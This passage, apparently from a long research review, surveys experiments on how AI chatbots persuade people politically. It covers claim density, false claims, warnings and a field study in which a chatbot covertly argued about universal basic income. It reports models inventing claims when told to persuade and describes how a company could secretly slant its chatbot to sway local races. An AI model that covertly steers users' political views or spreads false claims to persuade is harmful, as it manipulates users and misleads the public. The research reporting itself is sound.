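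If people's usual mistake is to reject true news, their wariness protects them from false stories but also makes it harder for a court or an electoral commission to convince them of what happened. The evidence that makes mass persuasion look difficult therefore also partly supports the worry about erosion. *Misinformation reloaded?* plays down the liar's dividend because people could already call genuine evidence fake, and whether they succeed depends mostly on partisanship and trust. This may be right about what AI adds, but the underlying distrust is no less harmful.

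### What the sceptics have conceded

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier treated AI's persuasive power as largely unproven. They mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, but called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further.

Two years later, *Don't Panic (Yet)* listed such relationships among six common arguments that deserved an answer. Simon and Altay now accepted that conversations with language models could significantly change people's opinions, and that bad actors could use the models to promote harmful opinions. They hoped that truth would have an advantage, because the models seemed to persuade people mainly with facts. That hope looks weaker now that Costello and colleagues have found that AI could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could refute them.

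By September 2026, Simon was calling AI's persuasiveness "pretty big news" and saying that five years earlier he would have doubted chatbots could beat experienced campaigners at getting people to donate. He now describes persuasiveness as the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Some of the original claims have held up better. Tailoring messages to individuals still seems to make them only slightly more persuasive, and the widely predicted wave of AI fakes did not decide the national elections of 2024.

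The sceptics' case now depends more on attention than it did in 2023, which makes it more vulnerable to change. People's basic caution about strangers probably won't change much in a decade, but how they get information can, as it did when smartphones spread. The case is strongest for rich democracies with many competing news organisations, where most of the evidence comes from. The 2023 paper acknowledged that AI might do more harm elsewhere, though it might also do more good.

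Simon has also shifted some of his concern to the loss of public trust. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, an undated article for Transformer, he worries that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could reduce trust in all of them. People might also come to think that politicians were using AI to interfere with elections, even if this hardly ever happened. He considers elected leaders who ignore the law a much bigger threat than persuasive machines.

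### Cheap arguments in a few hands

A critic can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about psychology and still worry about AI persuasion. *Sophistry on Steroids*, a draft paper by the University of Liverpool philosopher Robin McKenna, starts from the view that AI is about as persuasive as people are and may never be much better. McKenna worries that anyone with enough money and technology can use it on a huge scale. A few powerful actors could then supply most of the arguments people use to discuss public questions, even if every argument was honest.

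A company that wanted to stop a new tax could once have hired 1,000 people to argue against it. It would have had to find, train and pay them, and some might have refused or told a newspaper. A chatbot can make the same case to a million people without any of this. If other groups can't afford to do the same, people may hear many good arguments against the tax and few in favour.

Sceptics can reply that a million arguments have no effect if nobody listens. This is a strong argument about an unknown propagandist, but a weaker one about an AI company or a social media platform, which already has people's attention. Simon and Altay think AI companies are unlikely to let political parties target users through chatbots, and noted in 2025 that none had announced plans to do so. But a company can also steer its chatbot for its own purposes, as xAI did with Grok.

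### Slow persuasion and sudden panic

Institutions also rest on interests, habit and enforcement, which no message removes. Simon and Altay note that most mass persuasion fails when it conflicts with people's incentives. Campaigns urging people to quit smoking, for instance, achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. Likewise, people who need dollars to pay their taxes have a reason to keep using them whatever they read.

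Researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. This had no detectable effect on whether those people thought the election was legitimate. However, campaign advertisements are mostly meant to win support for a candidate, so a coordinated claim that officials had falsified the count might have a different effect.

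Nearly all of this evidence is about gradual changes in what individuals think. Kalla and Broockman point out that experiments like theirs measure how contact affects the people who receive it, not how everyone else then responds. That suited their question, because one person's vote doesn't usually depend on how her neighbours vote. In a bank run or a currency panic, each person's actions depend on what others do, so an average effect on individuals can be very misleading.

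In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show that a small change in one person's willingness to join can change what a whole crowd does. The same reasoning applies to a bank. Suppose it has 100 depositors, and the first will withdraw her money whatever happens, the second will do so once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All 100 withdraw. If the second depositor instead waits until two others have withdrawn, only the first withdraws and the bank survives. A rumour that made only the second depositor a little more nervous could therefore break the bank, although a survey of all 100 would find almost no change in their average opinion.

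Wariness gives less protection here too. A depositor with $10,000 in a bank and no deposit insurance might read a rumour that the bank is about to fail, and think there is only a 2% chance that it is true. If a failure would cost her the whole deposit, her expected loss from staying is $200, while moving the money takes ten minutes. She may well move it despite doubting the rumour. Deposit insurance would remove most of her reason to move it without changing her opinion of the rumour.

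A crisis also changes what people pay attention to and what information they want. People who would never read a stranger's post about banking start searching for news of their own bank, and may find few reliable reports. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have more influence where little other information is available, but even then they see no clear reason why it should have more influence than other content.

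One of their premises still applies. Anyone with a phone could start a rumour about a bank long before chatbots existed, so AI may not make bank panics much more common. If it doesn't, that will be because rumours were already easy to start or because safeguards such as deposit insurance work, and the small effects of campaign advertising will explain little of it.

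## How far AI changes minds in experiments

Sceptics such as Simon now accept that a chatbot can change someone's opinion in a ten-minute conversation. Researchers have run a great many experiments since 2024, which can show how large the change is, what produces it and how long it lasts.

### The usual design

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise", on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then talks with a randomly assigned chatbot that either argues for one side or discusses something unpolitical, and rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that heard the arguments finishes at 61 while the control group finishes at 51. The effect is the difference between the groups, 10 percentage points.

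An average rise of 10 points in support for a policy could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed put. It doesn't show how many people changed sides. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support the policy, where a 10-point rise means 10 more supporters in every hundred people. If 100 people each move from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale, the average rises by 10 points and all 100 become supporters, but if they each move from 20 to 30, the average rises just as much and none of them do.

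### Training and instructions matter more than size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants had to complete only two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more.

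Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were probably the same size.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. The method that worked best used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Big AI companies may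 therefore have less control over persuasive AI than over the assistants that most people use.

Instructions also made a difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques that work for human campaigners, such as moral reframing (arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

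Personalisation added very little. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This raised the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point. Many people have feared personalised political messages since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming to target voters in 2016. These results suggest that arguments that work on one person mostly work on others too.

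The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, training and instructions with personalisation could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Candidates and policies

Most voters have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a single policy question. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real campaigns and published the results in Nature in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the American experiment. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters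 1.5 points towards him.

Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The largest shift came when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

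This mostly fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that campaigns rarely change votes in general elections because voters have already heard the arguments. Few Americans had anything left to learn about Trump, while many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics. The explanation works less well for Canada and Poland, where voters also had party labels to guide them. David Rand, a senior author on the study, called the effect there "shockingly large".

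Chen and colleagues, who found that chatbots beat video advertisements, also compared seven recent models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who supported the side it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 11.8. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not directly comparable with the British averages.

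The direct comparison with video advertisements covered only four of the seven models. It was also limited to immigration because the minimum-wage video failed to play.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Skilled people are harder for AI to out-persuade than advertisements are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. The first three covered ten British policy questions. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for those who were ordinary members of the public.

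| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for the experiment, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

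The debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but changed opinions by only about one point more, which could be due to chance. The best individual persuader in the first two experiments fell 4 points short of the AI's average.

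The AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds to write, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points, even though the AI had more exchanges per conversation (6.4 on average, against 4.7). The AI therefore seems to have won by saying more rather than by finding better words. But the researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered.

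These contests suited AI in some ways. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. People might do better when speaking, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

### Why false claims work about as well as true ones

Hackenburg's team thinks AI persuades people mainly through claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, made per conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

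In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The gain per claim may shrink as the number of claims grows, since the 25 extra claims at full speed added only 4.2 points, or about 0.17 each.

Nobody knows exactly why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might also be more likely to include a point that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

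None of these explanations requires the claims to be true. If a chatbot tells someone that a policy cut hospital waiting times by 14% in Denmark, she probably doesn't know whether it did, and the next claim arrives before she can check. In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and both were about equally associated with changes in opinion.

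False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves, though. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 2025 experiments to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It seems more likely that persuasive models make false claims because they run out of true ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

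How much a persuader loses by sticking to the truth may therefore depend on the subject. Both sides of the minimum wage debate have plenty of real evidence, so a chatbot could argue about it at length without inventing anything. Little true evidence supports a false conspiracy theory, which may be why telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it so much worse at promoting such theories. Instructions to be truthful also don't guarantee accuracy. Lin's chatbots had them, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the ones supporting right-leaning candidates still made substantially more false claims than the ones supporting left-leaning candidates.

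Chen and colleagues found less support for claim density. The same instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect was 20.3 points with it and 17.4 without, but GPT-5's effect was only 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without. Opinions didn't change more in conversations with more named sources and numbers, but they did change more when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. However, a chatbot may make such suggestions mostly to people who are already changing their minds.

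The two teams also measured different things. Chen's team rated how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, while Hackenburg's counted every checkable claim. Claim density explains the British results well, but it may not explain the results for every model.

### Experiments that found less

In two experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither tailoring nor conversation made AI clearly more persuasive than a single general message. In May 2024, the researchers had GPT-4 try to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Some participants read the general message, some read one written for them personally, and some argued with the AI over six turns. The AI interviewed a fourth group in a way meant to help them find their own reasons to change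 their minds. All four methods moved opinion, by between about 2.5 and 4 points.

This seems to contradict the finding that conversation persuades people more than reading does, but both results could be right. Argyle's experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. If a message moved people by 3 points and a conversation was 50% more persuasive, the difference would be 1.5 points, which the researchers would probably have missed.

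The result still matters to anyone who wants to influence a large population, because messages are much easier to distribute than conversations. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, that people changed their views after just reading AI-written messages, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

AI also appears to weaken opinions more easily than it strengthens them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to make 1,968 people either more or less sure of their views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made people less confident, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident.

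If this is generally true, AI would be better at spreading doubt than at building loyalty, which would make erosion easier than the kind of capture that needs committed believers. However, Costello and colleagues found that AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories among people who were unsure about them. AI may be able to build a belief in someone who has no firm view, but have trouble strengthening one that is already strong.

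### Signatures and donations

Changing a survey answer commits people to nothing, so researchers have also tested whether AI can get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

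The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best of the eight let the chatbot mix the other seven and raised signing by 23.7 points. The chatbot could, for example, help people plan when and how to act, or ask for small commitments before larger ones.

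Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This makes sense, because people who already oppose nuclear weapons need a reason to act today rather than more facts about the weapons. The analysis was exploratory, though, so the pattern needs confirming.

It also suggests how AI could threaten an institution without changing many minds. If 20% of voters already suspect that an election was stolen, someone who wants them to protest doesn't need to persuade the other 80%. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, whereas protesters may lose a day's pay or end up in jail.

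The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* measured donations of real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give and got the givers to give more. The sums were small, though, and it isn't clear that the AI would have the same advantage when asking for £20 a month.

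### How much is left months later

Most of the change in opinion fades within a month. In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin's American experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, a median of ten months after the conversations, before going back in September 2026 to 2,782 people from their first three experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

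The 1.9 points remaining after ten months are some evidence that AI changed a few minds, since people who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long. But an effect this small would rarely matter in an election. A chatbot that persuaded voters in January would have lost about 85% of its effect by November, unless they kept talking to it. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

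The fading of persuasive effects gives much less protection when people have to decide quickly. A false story about a bank needs to convince depositors only until they have moved their money.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy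 than an ordinary label would.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Beforehand, some read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. These participants changed their views about half as much as the others, a difference of roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit. The warning had no clear effect on participants' general trust in AI.

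The two results differ because a warning that the AI is meant to persuade gives a reader a reason to look for what the message leaves out, while a label saying that AI wrote it doesn't tell her whether anything is missing. The European Union requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is closer to the label than to the warning, so the rule may do little against persuasion.

However, warnings made little or no difference in the experiments with slanted writing assistants and with believers in conspiracy theories. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the voters in Lin's experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The details of the warning may matter, or warnings may work better on political opinions than on beliefs about facts.

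Orchinik and Rand tested only chatbots instructed to persuade. Their warning might make people resist an honest chatbot with good evidence, much as warnings about deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so a school lesson about AI might have a weaker effect years later.

### Trust, rival persuaders and attention

The experiments mostly measured opinions about policies and candidates. Someone who changes her mind about the minimum wage may still accept that the legislature has the right to set it. Argyle and colleagues came closest to measuring the attitudes that institutions depend on, by asking whether people saw their opponents' views as reasonable and worthy of respect. The AI had weaker and less consistent effects on these attitudes than on policy opinions, even though it had moved people's opinions closer to their opponents'.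 A 10-point effect on a policy opinion therefore doesn't imply a 10-point loss of trust in courts or elections. The main results also concern what participants think rather than what they expect other people to do, which can matter more for a currency or a bank.

Participants in these experiments usually heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign, as Vargiu and Nai point out, many conflicting messages compete for attention. If both sides had equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. If one side had AI and the other relied on human volunteers, the side with AI might keep a lead of about 4 to 8 points, as in the table, for each person who talked to both. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even with equal access, the companies that build the models could still decide which positions the models will argue for.

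The researchers also paid participants. In the contests with human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, a long time to discuss a policy with a stranger. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views.

The number of people a message reaches can matter more than how much it persuades each of them. If 1 voter in 100 spends 15 minutes with a chatbot that moves her opinion by 13 points, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.13 points. An advertisement that moves people by only half a point but reaches half of all voters moves the average by 0.25 points, almost twice as far.

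## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Survey experiments can't show how many people would ever have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, because researchers pay every participant to have one. Most people open a chatbot for help with something else, and one that kept bringing up politics would soon annoy them.

Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot, let people use it for three months, and had it argue covertly with some of them.

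### An eight-week experiment

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The study's chatbot ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

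The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached;
- 1,106 had the same chatbot without the instruction;
- 632 also had it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued about basic income openly.

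In both kinds of persuasion, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view. The hidden instruction limited it to one or two sentences on the subject per conversation, and only where they fit. For example, someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get that help, followed by a remark that a basic income would make losing a job easier.

Basic income was a good topic for covert persuasion because few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the group with the hidden instruction to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and a list of suggested economic topics for all three groups,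 and the proportion rose to 60%. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the hidden-instruction group's conversations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to twice that. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In an imaginary vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

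### Few openings and weak arguments

The 40% who saw nothing explain only part of the gap. The researchers also counted the people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side at least once, a stricter test than a mention. By this measure, the hidden instruction raised exposure by 51 percentage points. The average shift across everyone was about 0.034 standard deviations, so if the instruction affected only the people it reached, each of them moved by 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.068 after rounding.

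So reaching everybody would only have doubled the effect, to 0.068, which is still about a fifth of that of one open conversation. The effect was small more because the chatbot's remarks were weak than because they were rare.

The models were able to persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the covert remarks contained a median of only 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. If AI persuades people by making many claims, as Hackenburg's team thinks, a sentence or two can't change opinions much.

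The effect of the covert remarks had also had time to fade. People gave their opinions right after the open conversation, but many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those who had done so in the previous seven days, it was 0.059. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

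More exposure did not produce a larger effect. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. Weekly surveys also didn't show opinions drifting further over time. A second remark may add little if it repeats the first, or people who often discuss money may have firmer views about it. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

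One result from the first four weeks bears more directly on shared narratives. In the trial where the chatbot secretly gave some people a favourable account of social media, the overall effect had shrunk to 0.03 standard deviations after nine weeks. But those people were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and that difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks later. Their beliefs about expert opinion stayed changed for longer than most of their own opinions did. This result comes from only one of five survey questions, so it needs replicating, but few experiments on AI persuasion have measured anything similar.

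### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has far more opportunity to persuade when the user raises the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

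Some people do ask AI for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter facing dozens of local contests, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined to answer at first.

Surveys give higher figures. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in mid-October, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That was 15% of chatbot users, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the people who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

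*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports the highest figures, which come from Jonathan Nagler of New York University. Between 5% and 18% of queries in his Grok and ChatGPT data were political, and most of these asked for facts.

These numbers are compatible because Pew counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. If 100 chatbot users have 50 conversations each in a month, and 15 of them ask about the election in two conversations each, then 15% of the users have asked about it, but only 30 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.6%, were about it.

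Definitions of politics also vary. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, counts tasks such as drafting a complaint to a government agency as political, and found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower definition and puts politics at about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

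The source of the data matters too. The share in Zu's study differed several-fold between platforms, partly because people had chosen to publish some of the conversations. Grok answers many questions in public on X, where people argue about the news, so its users may well ask about politics more often than Claude's users do.

Political use rises sharply around a vote. On Election Day 2026, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in September. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related use was just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 presidential vote.

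Even so, the effect on a national race would probably be small. Suppose one company answered everybody in Pew's 8%, and its slanted answers moved each of them 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters. The average opinion of all adults would move about 0.3 points. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

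That last point is weaker for obscure contests, where even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help in deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. The 40% in Pew's survey who wanted suggestions on how to choose make up about 3% of all adults. A company could slant its chatbot's suggestion in an election for a judge with 100,000 voters. If 3,000 of them followed it and would otherwise have split evenly, the company's candidate would gain 1,500 votes and the opponent would lose 1,500, changing the margin by 3 percentage points. Capturing a local court might therefore be easier than capturing a national government, if most voters who want suggestions used the same chatbot and it recommended a candidate.

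People also talk to chatbots differently after an election result. Zu compared Americans' chatbot conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Trump the winner in 2024. Politics didn't come up much more often after the call, but the political conversations became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme. A slanted chatbot would have more political opinion and emotion to respond to in the hours after a disputed result than in an ordinary week.

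### Paying for attention, and losing users

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to get people to talk to one. Zhongren Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded with a language model includes that expense. Suppose a campaign spends $2 on advertising and 10 cents on computing for each person who agrees to chat, and 3 in 100 of these people change their vote. Each changed vote then costs $70, about $67 of which goes to advertising. Free computing would save only about $3 per changed vote. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would save $35, so better models could cut the price considerably even if advertising stayed expensive.

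An AI company already has its users' attention, but it could lose users by trying to persuade them. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the researchers' chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for seeming to try to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, and people's behaviour changed less than their answers. They sent about as many messages as everybody else and trusted the chatbot about as much. But the researchers were paying them to use it, so the experiment can't show how many would have left for a rival.

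People would more easily notice a chatbot that argued harder. They rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that chatted about autumn. The researchers also took 437 messages that had led to covert persuasion and generated new replies with the chatbot instructed to persuade openly. A model trained to predict which answers users like scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases.

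Suspicion of bias can make a chatbot less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT's corrections were 28% less effective on people who saw a message saying that its training data leaned towards the other party's sources, along with a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. A milder message without the picture made the corrections 23% less effective. The stronger message reduced the corrections' effect on both Democrats and Republicans, with no clear difference between them, and the reduction was no larger among strong partisans.

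People who read it kept taking part and wrote longer replies than the control group. Afterwards they were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let AI challenge their political and economic opinions again, and their trust in chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations. If one company's campaign is exposed, people might therefore trust its honest competitors a little less too.

This protection is limited. Nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest message, and users of a secretly slanted chatbot would get no such message until somebody discovered the slant. Backlash also depends on users wanting to leave and having another chatbot to switch to. A company whose customers like its politics would lose few of them, and users would have no alternative if a government allowed only one chatbot.

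### Why the experiment could mislead in either direction

Some features of the field experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. Opinions about basic income are easy to change, unlike most opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and nudged them to talk about economics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot instructed to argue about abortion would have had very few chances to do so.

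Other features of the study could have made the effect look weaker. The instruction to the models was deliberately mild, and nobody had post-trained them to persuade. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. A real company could slant everything its chatbot wrote about politics, or the sources it drew on, which would give it many more chances to persuade people than a single policy does. Outside auditors would also have more chances to detect the slant.

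The largest uncertainty is the effect of longer use, since eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use a chatbot. The table shows what would happen if each eight-week period had the same effect as the first, under three assumptions about how much the effect fades.

| What happens to earlier effects | Total after one year (SD) | Total after three years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| They never fade | 0.22 | 0.66 |
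| 60% of what remains fades each month | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 85% soon fades and 15% is permanent | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The second row roughly matches what survey experiments have found after one month, and the third matches Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up after ten. The weekly surveys don't support the first row. If the third row is right, three years of covert persuasion would move people about a third as far as one open conversation does at first, but it would move all of a company's users in the same direction. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended but dropped it because the initial effect was small, so nobody knows how much of it was permanent.

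### A test that could settle it

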